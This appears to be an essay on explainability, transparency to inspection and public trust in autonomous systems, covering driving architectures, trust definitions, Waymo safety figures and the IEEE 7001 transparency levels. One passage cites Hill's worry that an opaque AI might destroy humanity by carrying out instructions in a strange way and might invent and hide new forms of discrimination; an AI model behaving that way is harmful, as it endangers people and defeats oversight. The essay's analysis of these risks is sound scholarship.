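# Explainability, interpretability and run-time knowledge models as conditions for public trust in autonomous systems

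## Autonomous systems and what it means to trust them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues given goals in a changing environment without a person deciding each step. Self-driving cars are the best-known example; others include delivery robots in factories and software that runs electricity grids. By September 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 such rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to figures from the state regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

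Many engineers and ethicists hold that people will not, or should not, accept autonomous systems unless someone can inspect how these systems reach their decisions. The claim combines a technical idea, that designers can make a system's reasons visible, with a psychological and political one, that people who can see those reasons will trust the system more, or more wisely. Judging the claim requires understanding how such a system gets from sensing to acting, and what it means to trust it.

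### One decision of a self-driving car

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) describes an autonomous system as a combination of five functions: perception, reflection, goal management, planning and knowledge management. A thermostat needs none of them, because it reads one number and follows a fixed rule. A system needs all five when its surroundings are hard to interpret, change by themselves and force it to choose between goals.

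A car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards an intersection when the traffic light 40 metres ahead turns red. A pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and three other vehicles are nearby, one of them close behind.

The car's cameras and other sensors produce streams of numbers. *Perception* turns these numbers into objects the system has concepts for, such as a red traffic light 40 metres away, a standing pedestrian, and three cars, each with a position and a speed.

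*Reflection* assembles the items into a model of the car and its surroundings. The model includes variables, such as the speed of the car behind, and changes that might come next, such as the pedestrian stepping out or the car behind braking late. Stored knowledge fills gaps in the model. For example, a detailed map can supply the position of the stop line, and an entry on the type of vehicle behind can supply its maximum speed and acceleration. Engineers call this a run-time model because the system keeps updating it as the car drives.

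*Goal management* selects goals that are compatible in the present situation from a set the designers fixed in advance. Some goals are outcomes to avoid, above all collision. Others are outcomes to achieve, such as passenger comfort, low fuel use or arrival at the destination. When a car has to stop for a traffic light, goal management drops the goal of keeping up speed because it conflicts with stopping. It keeps the goal of reaching the destination, since stopping only delays arrival.

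*Planning* calculates the commands to the brakes, accelerator and steering. To stop from 50 kilometres an hour within 40 metres, the car must slow by about 2.4 metres per second every second. This is much gentler than an emergency stop and gives the driver behind time to react.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) presents a newer version of the architecture, in which the system executes only the first action of its plan and then senses the scene again. For safe driving, Sifakis and Harel put one cycle of the five functions at about a tenth of a second, during which this car travels about 1.4 metres. Stopping at the light therefore takes nearly sixty cycles, and in any of them the pedestrian may step off the kerb and make a new plan necessary. A whole trip may take hundreds of thousands of cycles.

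*Knowledge management* maintains and adds to the store of knowledge that the other functions use. If the stored map lacks this traffic light, knowledge management adds it. Sifakis calls the store the knowledge base and moves it to the centre of the design. The system also monitors both its own state and the world outside, so a low battery can give rise to a goal just as a red light can. In the same article, Sifakis distinguishes physical constraints, such as a concrete barrier that stops a car, from norms, such as a red light that only forbids it to go on. People demand reasons for conduct that is possible but prohibited, such as running the light.

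*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) applies much the same division of labour to telecommunications networks, so the approach is not specific to road vehicles.

### Learned parts and written parts

Autonomous systems usually perceive their surroundings with neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. To recognise a red light, the network takes in the picture as brightness values, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a score for "red light". An engineer can print every parameter and still struggle to tell which feature of the picture determined the score because, as Sifakis puts it, the score emerges from the interaction of millions of parameters and not from explicit rules.

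Designers can write down the remaining functions, with traffic law as rules, vehicle motion as equations, the priorities among goals as an ordering, and the road as a map with labelled lanes and junctions. Someone who wants to know why the car braked can then find that the model contained a red light at 40 metres, a rule required a stop, and the plan satisfied the rule. Engineers can also prove properties of the written components. Sifakis and Harel propose "relative verification", which means proving these components correct on the assumption that the learned ones are.

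The planner depends on the network to identify objects correctly. If the network mistook a red light for a shop sign, the planner would drive on, and an engineer who read the log afterwards would find that it had followed every rule. Written decision rules let the engineer inspect how the system gets from its model of the world to an action, but not how the network produced that model.

Some developers do not divide the system this way. An end-to-end system uses a single network to turn sensor data into steering and braking, and it need not contain a human-readable model of the scene or list of goals. Sifakis and Harel argue instead for a hybrid design that combines learned perception with explicitly programmed decision-making, and they accept that it involves trade-offs between trustworthiness and performance. Sifakis, whose own architecture is modular, sees growing interest in moving away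 from the end-to-end designs that the self-driving industry adopted early on.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control them. Trust therefore matters only when the person has something to lose. Predictability alone does not create trust, because someone can be predictably harmful. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news, which makes employees less willing to risk speaking up.

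In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) apply the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer's "willingness" comes one step after the attitude, closer to intention. For most purposes, both definitions can be treated as describing a person's willingness to depend on something that may fail, when they would lose something if it did.

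*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) reports the traditional view among philosophers that we merely rely on a shelf to hold our books, whereas we trust conscious agents, who can have motives and can apologise. Mayer and colleagues also assumed that the trusted party seems to act of its own will. These views raise the question of whether anyone can trust a car. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) avoids this difficulty by limiting its account to machines to which the user attributes intent. The philosophers have a point about betrayal and apology, but the distinction matters little here because the passenger runs the same risk whether or not the car has a mind.

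Trustworthiness is a property of a system and does not depend on whether anyone trusts it, since trust is a state of a person. Sifakis and Harel call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unforeseen events. For safety-critical systems, Sifakis has in mind failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours. Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness relative to a "contract", an implicit or explicit statement of what the system is supposed to do. A car may then be trustworthy for keeping its lane but not for merging, so a question about whether people trust the car needs to specify what they trust it to do.

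Sifakis goes further and holds that an autonomous system's trustworthiness depends on both how it behaves and how it uses its knowledge to make decisions. Accepting this view means accepting part of the case for inspection, because a good safety record may not show how the system reached its decisions.

Reliance is a matter of behaviour, such as whether a person leaves the car in control or takes over. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated aid and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Devitt describes the reverse, where people sign away their data to apps they do not trust because the benefits are too good to refuse. The slogan "No trust, no use", which Devitt also quotes, is therefore too strong. People's reports of their own trust do not reliably track their behaviour either. In *Dave...I can assure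 you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of methods for influencing users' trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise the trust that people reported, but their behaviour did not match their reports. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to get users' behaviour right, since they can observe it.

Acceptance and adoption are broader than trust. Acceptance is people's readiness to have a system in use around them, and adoption is its actual uptake by customers, firms or cities. The 1.5 million California rides are a measure of adoption. They don't show how many passengers trusted the car and how many took it for another reason, such as running late, and they are even weaker evidence of what pedestrians thought.

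### Warranted trust

Users can trust a trustworthy system by luck. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is to change how well the system keeps its contract and see whether the trust changes too. They give the example of a user who trusts a program because its interface looks polished. Polished interfaces and good models often go together, since a rich developer may well produce both. But this user would still trust the program if its model got worse and its interface stayed the same, so the trust is unwarranted. Experimenters can apply the test by measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again.

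Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out the four combinations in a two-by-two table and gives designers the goal of avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it makes people wary of a bad system.

Jacovi and colleagues divide warranted trust into intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how a system reasons, and extrinsic trust, which comes from seeing how it performs. They count test results, records from actual use and expert opinion among the sources of extrinsic trust. A patient may have intrinsic trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies, and extrinsic trust in one with a long history of correct diagnoses. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust, and only if the person understands the system's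 true reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. A passenger who does not know how a car should merge gains no intrinsic trust from even the clearest explanation of how it merged.

### A car that is worse in fog

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, describes the ideal as an exact match between a user's trust and what the system can do, visible in the absence of misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated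 controllers.

A hypothetical example shows how the difference adds up. A self-driving car handles 99% of situations correctly in clear weather and 80% in fog. Its riders can take the wheel at any time, and when they do, they handle 97% correctly in clear weather and 90% in fog. The results for three riders over 1,000 situations, 100 of them in fog, are as follows.

| Rider | Failures in clear weather | Failures in fog | Total |
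|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the car | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Never relies on it | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Relies on it only in clear weather | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The selective rider has the fewest expected failures in any mix of clear and foggy situations. If *f* is the share of foggy situations, the expected failures per thousand are 10 + 190*f* for the rider who always relies on the car, 30 + 70*f* for the one who never does, and 10 + 90*f* for the selective one. Never relying on the car leads to fewer failures than always relying on it only when more than a sixth of situations are foggy.

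Over the 1,000 situations, the car gets 97.1% right and a human driver 96.3%. Someone who knew only these averages would correctly judge the car's overall reliability, but would leave it in charge all the time, even in fog, where it is more likely to fail. Their trust would lack what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it would not change with the system's capability from one moment to the next. A rider can learn from the car's track record that fog degrades its performance, but needs information about the system's present state to know whether this evening's mist already counts as fog for its sensors.

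Calibrated trust also differs from a rule about when to rely on the car. A rider who managed only 75% in fog should leave the car in charge there too, while trusting it less than on a clear day. Trust can also be calibrated without being warranted. Suppose the selective rider takes over in fog only because fog makes her nervous. Her trust matches the car's abilities, but she would still take over if engineers raised its performance in fog to 99%. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise states that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

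### People who never chose the system

A pedestrian near a self-driving car did not order it or agree to its terms, and unlike the rider, she cannot take the wheel. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that researchers studying trusted AI have said too little about people in her position. These researchers assume a user who assesses a particular system, decides to accept the risk and acts on that decision. Members of the public mostly cannot do any of this. They lack the expertise and time to assess the systems around them, often do not know when they are dealing with one, and have no choice to make about adopting it. Their distrust also puts little pressure on companies, since they are not customers who can stop using the product.

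Public trust therefore needs its own definition. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) sort the literature by who trusts and what they trust. Those who trust may be users, subjects (people a system affects without their choosing it) or controllers (people who build, buy, monitor or regulate it). Each may trust the technology, the organisation behind it, or structures such as laws and sanctions. User trust is the trust of people who knowingly operate or ride in a system, usually in the system itself. Public trust is the trust of people at large, including bystanders, and much of it is trust in makers and regulators. For example, a resident may have a low opinion of driverless cars but accept them on her street because she expects the authorities to remove them if they prove dangerous.

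Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the training and regulation behind the role, not because they have examined the individual. Knowles and Richards think public trust in AI has to grow in the same way, through rules that institutions visibly enforce. They state that the lack of public trust has little to do with people's inability to understand how the systems work. If they are right, better explanations for passengers will do little for public trust. However, their case rests more on sociological theory than on measurement. They also give a pivotal role to documentation that outside auditors can check, which institutions need to do their work even though the public will never read it.

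## The argument that adoption requires transparency to inspection

Knowles and Richards want auditors to check AI systems on the public's behalf. Other writers go further, arguing that people will refuse to live with a system unless someone can examine its individual decisions. They call such a system "transparent to inspection", a phrase from a handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

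### From a mortgage to a robot

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the program cannot discriminate because it never receives an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and of ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

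Whether anyone can find out why a bank's program rejected an application depends on how the program works. With a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think this may prove nearly impossible. A decision tree is easier to examine because it consists of questions about the applicant, and each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. An auditor can follow a rejected application down the tree and may discover that the program penalises people who were born in poor areas or used to live in them. The bank kept race out of the program, but old addresses carried much of the same information.

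The ten test applications are enough to show that the program discriminates, without anyone inspecting its internals. Inspecting them shows how it discriminates, which the bank needs to know to fix the program. The court may also want to know this when judging it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for this kind of openness when a program takes over work with a social side, because it then inherits what people expect of the humans who used to do that work. Those expectations include transparency, predictability, resistance to manipulation and somebody to take the blame. A robot arm that must avoid crushing people poses new programming problems but, in their view, no new ethical ones. Driving involves both kinds of work. A car must avoid hitting people, as the robot arm must, but it also has to give way, wait its turn and obey signals that it could physically ignore.

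Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, applied the phrase "transparent to inspection" to robots and defined it. They were responding to the Principles of Robotics, a set of rules published by the EPSRC, a British research council. One principle holds that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, so that the robot does not deceive vulnerable users. Theodorou and colleagues thought this too weak, since a manufacturer could satisfy it by putting a manual online. They call a robot transparent to inspection if its end user can request accurate interpretations of its capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, and reports of unexpected events, all in a form people can understand.

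Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected a programmer or auditor with training and time to do the inspecting. With this definition, Theodorou and colleagues instead have in mind the person the robot serves, such as an elderly patient who misses her medication because she is afraid of a care robot and refuses to use it. Whether adoption requires inspection depends heavily on which of these people must be able to inspect the system.

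### The argument step by step

The roboticist Alan Winfield made the link to the public explicit in a 2017 blog post. He called transparency a foundational requirement for public trust, on the principle that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. The post also described the project that led to the IEEE 7001 standard on transparency. In the same year, The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust* argued that a system's working well is not enough, and that people also need explanations and some form of recourse when things go wrong. Together, these writers' claims yield an argument with four premises:

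1. Autonomous systems will sometimes fail in ways that testing did not foresee.
2. People can find and repair the cause of such a failure only if they can inspect the decisions that led to it.
3. If nobody knows the cause, nobody can hold anyone to account.
4. The public will not accept systems for whose failures nobody answers.
5. Therefore, the public will accept autonomous systems only if someone can inspect their decisions.

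The reasoning is valid. Given that unforeseen failures will occur, the other premises are that the public accepts the system only if someone answers for its failures, that someone answers for them only if someone can find their causes, and that someone can find their causes only if someone can inspect the system's decisions. It follows that the public accepts the system only if someone can inspect its decisions.

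The argument concludes that inspection is necessary for acceptance, not that it is sufficient. Few people would ride in a car that crashed every week, even if they could inspect all its decisions. An experiment in which explanations raise trust shows that inspection helps, but not that people would refuse a system without it. A single widely accepted system that nobody can inspect would refute the conclusion.

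As written, the argument is a prediction. It becomes a norm if we change "will not accept" to "should not accept" in the fourth premise and adjust the conclusion to match. Sales figures can refute the prediction but not the norm, because people may buy something they should not accept, as millions of drivers did with leaded petrol.

### How well the premises hold

Few people dispute that autonomous systems will fail in unforeseen ways. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not enter a good move for every possible position, and a program restricted to moves they had thought of would have played no better than they did. To build a stronger player than themselves, they had to give up predicting its moves, though they still had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to lead to a win. Designers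 of driving systems also cannot list every street scene in advance, so they too have to rely on confidence in the system's results.

The claim that repair requires inspection is too strong. In the mortgage case, testers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a past address. If the verdict changes, they have found a cause without inspecting the program. On a form with 20 yes-or-no entries, changing one entry at a time takes 20 more applications. But if an old address counts against people only when combined with something else, such as a recent change of job, testers may need to try combinations of entries, and there are 2²⁰, or just over a million. A camera image contains far more than 20 values, so it has far more combinations. Engineers can also retrain a network on more examples of the situation in which it failed and check that the failure has gone, without learning what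 caused it. However, they then have little assurance about similar situations.

Inspection is often the easiest way to find the cause of a robot's misbehaviour, and sometimes the only practical one. Theodorou and colleagues compare it to ordinary debugging, in which a developer can watch which action the robot selects and trace what triggered it. They also note that misbehaviour is often easier to recognise than to diagnose, so a robot that raises an alarm when something looks wrong has not necessarily located the fault.

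The premise that accountability requires transparency holds if accountability includes learning from errors, but not if it means only compensating victims. A legislature can make manufacturers pay for every injury their cars cause, whatever the reason. *How to make robots that we can trust* suggests an insurance scheme modelled on New Zealand's accident compensation, which covers injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Victims can therefore be compensated even if the cause remains unknown. Theodorou and colleagues give the example of a military system that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and attacks it. Since the damage is irreversible, they argue, people must also use the error to prevent later ones, and for that they need to know what went wrong.

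Knowing the cause of a bad outcome does not guarantee that anyone will take responsibility for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an official who can override an AI system but will be blamed if the override goes wrong. He is better off following the system and blaming it for bad outcomes, and a complete log of its reasoning would support his excuse.

The premise that the public will refuse systems it cannot inspect has the least evidence behind it in these writings. *How to make robots that we can trust* conceded that nobody had yet run the relevant experiments and called its prerequisites "educated guesses". Theodorou and colleagues likewise asked for further work to test their beliefs. A reader who commented on Winfield's post doubted that the public wants to look inside. The reader wrote that people want food that will not make them sick, but they don't go to watch how a cow becomes a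 burger, and they assume that the right people are keeping an eye on things.

This comment counts against the argument only if customers must do the inspecting themselves. Food inspectors enter slaughterhouses, and people might stop buying meat if they learned that nobody was allowed in. The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that some competent person must be able to inspect the system and the public must believe that this person does.

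Openness can make a system less useful to the people it serves. In *Robot transparency, trust and utility*, Wortham and Theodorou reviewed the literature and found the relationship between the three to be complex, particularly outside industry. A companion robot for children may work partly because the child treats it as more than a machine, and showing the child how it works could spoil that. Such cases are evidence that allowing inspection is not sufficient for adoption, and they give some designers a reason not to allow it.

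### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients accepted both drugs because they worked, and regulators today approve drugs mainly on the results of trials. If a measured record is enough for people to accept a drug, it might also be enough for them to accept an autonomous car.

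Medicine also shows how an explanation can mislead. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. A patient who asked for the reasons behind the surgery would have received a clear, confident and wrong explanation.

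Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that this preference is reason enough for designers to take interpretability seriously. They disagree with authors who consider a preference for interpretable medical systems a potential "lethal prejudice" because it may reduce accuracy and therefore lead to deaths.

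An interpretable program can lead to more correct diagnoses than a more accurate opaque one if doctors follow it more often. Suppose that doctors on their own diagnose 85% of cases correctly, an opaque program 95% and an interpretable program 92%. If doctors follow the opaque program in half their cases and the interpretable one in nine out of ten, they will get 90% right with the first and 91.3% with the second. The interpretable program loses this advantage once doctors follow the opaque one in more than 63% of cases. The advantage therefore depends on doctors' reluctance to follow the opaque program, which might fade if the program has a good record.

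The comparison with drugs has limits. Aspirin remains the same compound from year to year, but a software update can change overnight how every car in a fleet behaves. The fleet's earlier record then describes a system that is no longer on the road. Drug trials also assign patients to treatments at random, while a taxi company chooses where and when its cars drive.

### Opaque people

A loan officer may dislike an unshaven applicant within seconds, then sincerely cite his income as the reason for turning him down. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque in this way. They suspect that people demand too much of machines because people overestimate how transparent humans are. We accept a judge's short statement of the considerations that counted without asking her to describe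 her brain processes, and Zerilli and colleagues think machines should have to provide the same kind of reasons and no more.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that opaque AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this settles the matter. The hidden processes behind human behavior evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from each other. AI systems differ in their training data and goals, and they change quickly. Hill worries about extreme outcomes, such as an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions in a strange way, and about discrimination. He argues that humans will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an opaque system may invent new ways and hide them better. The bank's use of old addresses is a mild example of this.

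In a driving test, an examiner who has watched a learner for forty minutes can assume that the learner will also recognise a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, because people who can see and drive generally can. The examiner has no comparable grounds for assuming this about a neural network. Hill concedes that this difference might disappear if a single kind of opaque AI changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time and found it as predictable as humans. A long record can therefore resolve part of his worry, provided the system stays the same.

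Engineers can also use explanations to redesign a machine, which they cannot do with a person. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. The explanation that the software "believed" the nose was too high would be true, and a similar explanation might be enough for a person's actions, but it omits the reliance on a single sensor, which was the design choice engineers needed to change.

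Zerilli and colleagues object that it is unfair to ask more of machines than of people. Even if they are right, the public may do so anyway, so their objection does little to weaken the prediction that adoption requires transparency. Theodorou and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people blame a robot for a failure more readily than they blame a human co-worker.

### Seeing a system and being able to change it

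*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises the assumption that seeing a system is enough to know how it works and govern it, and lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. In the mortgage case, a rejected applicant who received the decision tree would still need the skill to read it, a court willing to hear her and a law against what the bank was doing. *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that nobody can hold algorithms to account without a critical audience.

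Full disclosure also has drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* discusses several, including the loss of privacy when training data become public, the loss of a company's competitive edge and the risk that people will game a system once they know its rules. For example, a driver who knew the exact gap a robotaxi needs before pulling out could keep it waiting at a junction. These drawbacks arise mostly from publishing a system's workings to everyone, and they are much smaller if a regulator examines the system under a duty of confidentiality.

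Inspection may still be necessary, but this shows that it achieves little without people who can interpret the results and have the power to act on them. Winfield himself wrote that public trust requires accountability as well as transparency.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the hardest case for the prediction, because people already use them in large numbers. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. In California alone, it provided 1.5 million rides in September 2026, which Hubbard calculates as about 357,000 a week. According to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026), the company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

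Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, which it describes as offering "an unprecedented level of transparency". The page shows how often the cars crash and how the company calculated the comparison, but not why a particular car braked or turned.

The company's latest analysis covers about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarises an independent study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

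| Type of crash | Miles covered | Compared with human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 271 million | 82% fewer (841 fewer crashes) | Waymo |
| Airbag deployment | 271 million | 82% fewer (357 fewer) | Waymo |
| Serious injury or worse | 271 million | 95% fewer (55 fewer) | Waymo |
| Crashes in the IIHS study | about 50 million | 68% fewer (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles) | TechSpot |

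The IIHS average combines cities with very different results. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) singles out Austin as the exception to the favourable results. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) is sceptical of the comparison and points out that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record does not carry over to rural roads.

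How much the record proves depends on the standard applied. If 55 fewer serious crashes amount to a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance and Waymo had about three. Allowing for chance variation in so small a count, and taking the human benchmark as exact, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. On these figures, the cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of road.

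Road mileage cannot yet show that the cars meet Sifakis's target for safety-critical systems, one failure in a hundred million hours. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Even if the cars had never failed in that time, statisticians could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 22 times the target. Demonstrating the target would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 6 billion miles. This would take almost 29 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo gave in an earlier update. A fleet five times as large could do it in about six years, but only if no software update changed the system in the meantime. To show that failures are this rare, engineers need evidence from inside the system as well as from the road.

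Crash statistics also leave out harm that involves no crash. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who have both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish between how safely the car moves and what happens to its riders and the people it passes. They argue that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

Inspection by passengers cannot explain the growth in rides, because Waymo's published record does not let them examine the car's decisions. Statistics may explain part of it, but rides had already grown 25-fold by April 2025, when the record was far shorter than it is now. Passengers may have relied on friends' experience or the company's name, or simply been curious. Larger service areas and more cars would also have raised the total. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust suggests a way to separate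 these causes by checking whether demand falls in a city after its crash record gets worse. The available totals don't allow this. September 2026 was Waymo's busiest month in California, two months after the IIHS reported the modest result for San Francisco, but the state total includes Los Angeles, where the result was much better.

Statistics probably matter more to institutions than to riders. According to Quartz, Waymo reports its crashes to federal safety authorities and has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on safety research. The authorities and Swiss Re both have the expertise to interpret crash data. Their involvement fits the weaker conclusion that people accept a system when they believe competent others are monitoring it. It does not show that these institutions need to inspect individual decisions, since much of the data they receive is also about outcomes.

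The prediction therefore fails if it means that riders will refuse a car whose decisions they cannot inspect. It may still hold if it means that somebody must be able to inspect those decisions. Waymo's own engineers presumably can, and no robotaxi service has yet shown whether people would keep riding after a serious crash that even the manufacturer could not explain.

The norm does not depend on ridership. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California. On those miles, none of the people a car might injure ordered it.

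## What users, investigators and regulators need to see

Different people need different information about an autonomous system. A passenger may want one sentence on why the car stopped, while a crash investigator may need every sensor reading from the seconds before an impact. IEEE 7001, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE, turns these needs into requirements that an assessor can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) present the draft in *IEEE P7001* and believe it is the first attempt at a transparency standard. The IEEE has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021, but the levels given here come from the draft, in Winfield and colleagues' shortened version for robots.

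Transparency, as the draft defines it, means that a system or the people who designed it pass information to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented at a level of detail and in a form that are meaningful to that person. Because designers can supply the information, a manual or a record of design decisions can count. An accurate log of a million lines does not provide transparency to a passenger who cannot read it. The draft rules out deceptive as well as false information, so a selection of true facts that leaves a false impression does not qualify either.

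Winfield and colleagues reserve the word "explainability" for the part of transparency that non-experts can use. Following Theodorou and colleagues, they also expect people to be able to ask about a past moment or period, as accident investigators must.

### Five groups, each with its own scale

The draft's five groups are users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The first two are laypeople. Each group has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5 (the most the drafters considered achievable). To award a level, an assessor checks whether the robot or its documentation has the property the level describes.

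| Level | For end users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry standard format, plus high-level decisions |
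| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those high-level decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

A robot must meet all the requirements of levels 1 to 3 for investigators before it can reach level 4. The users' levels don't build on each other in this way, so a designer may offer a simulation without a manual. The working group set level 1 to match what a well-designed robot of the time already had or could easily be given. It intended the higher levels to challenge designers, and the "why" and "what if" functions were still being researched in 2021.

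A user might want level 4 in a care robot, for example. Someone who lives with one can ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine, and so learn what to expect beforehand. Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge research in which such explanations made people over-confident.

For the general public, level 1 requires the robot to identify itself as a machine, and level 2 adds information about the data it collects. Certifiers need at least documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system, and at higher levels they may need the system's source code and the origin of its training data. The levels for lawyers mostly concern the company. They start with certified quality management, then add an assessment of ethical risks, procedures for ethical governance and, at level 4, complete audit trails of all three.

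### A vacuum cleaner for hospitals

Winfield and colleagues apply the draft to nextVac, a fictional company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell a new model to hospitals and care homes. Before designing the new model, the company specifies a level for each group.

| Group | Level | What nextVac must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
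| Public | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information on the data it stores |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and its testing, and a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 3 | A standard-format log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, governance procedures and audit trails |

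The company also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It rejects the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It decides against logging reasons because the robot does not learn.

Suppose the robot turns round in a corridor and a resident trips over it. The log records the time, the sensor readings, the motor commands and the decision to return to the charger. It does not record the reason for that decision, but an investigator who sees a battery reading of 9% can guess it. For a robot that weighs dozens of considerations at once, such as a self-driving car, such guesses soon become unreliable, so the case for level 4 is much stronger.

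Level 3 in the specification includes level 1, a recording of the surroundings, yet nextVac promises that its log will hold no personal data. In a care home, ordinary video would break that promise. The company might avoid this by recording only distance measurements, which show that someone was in the corridor without showing who.

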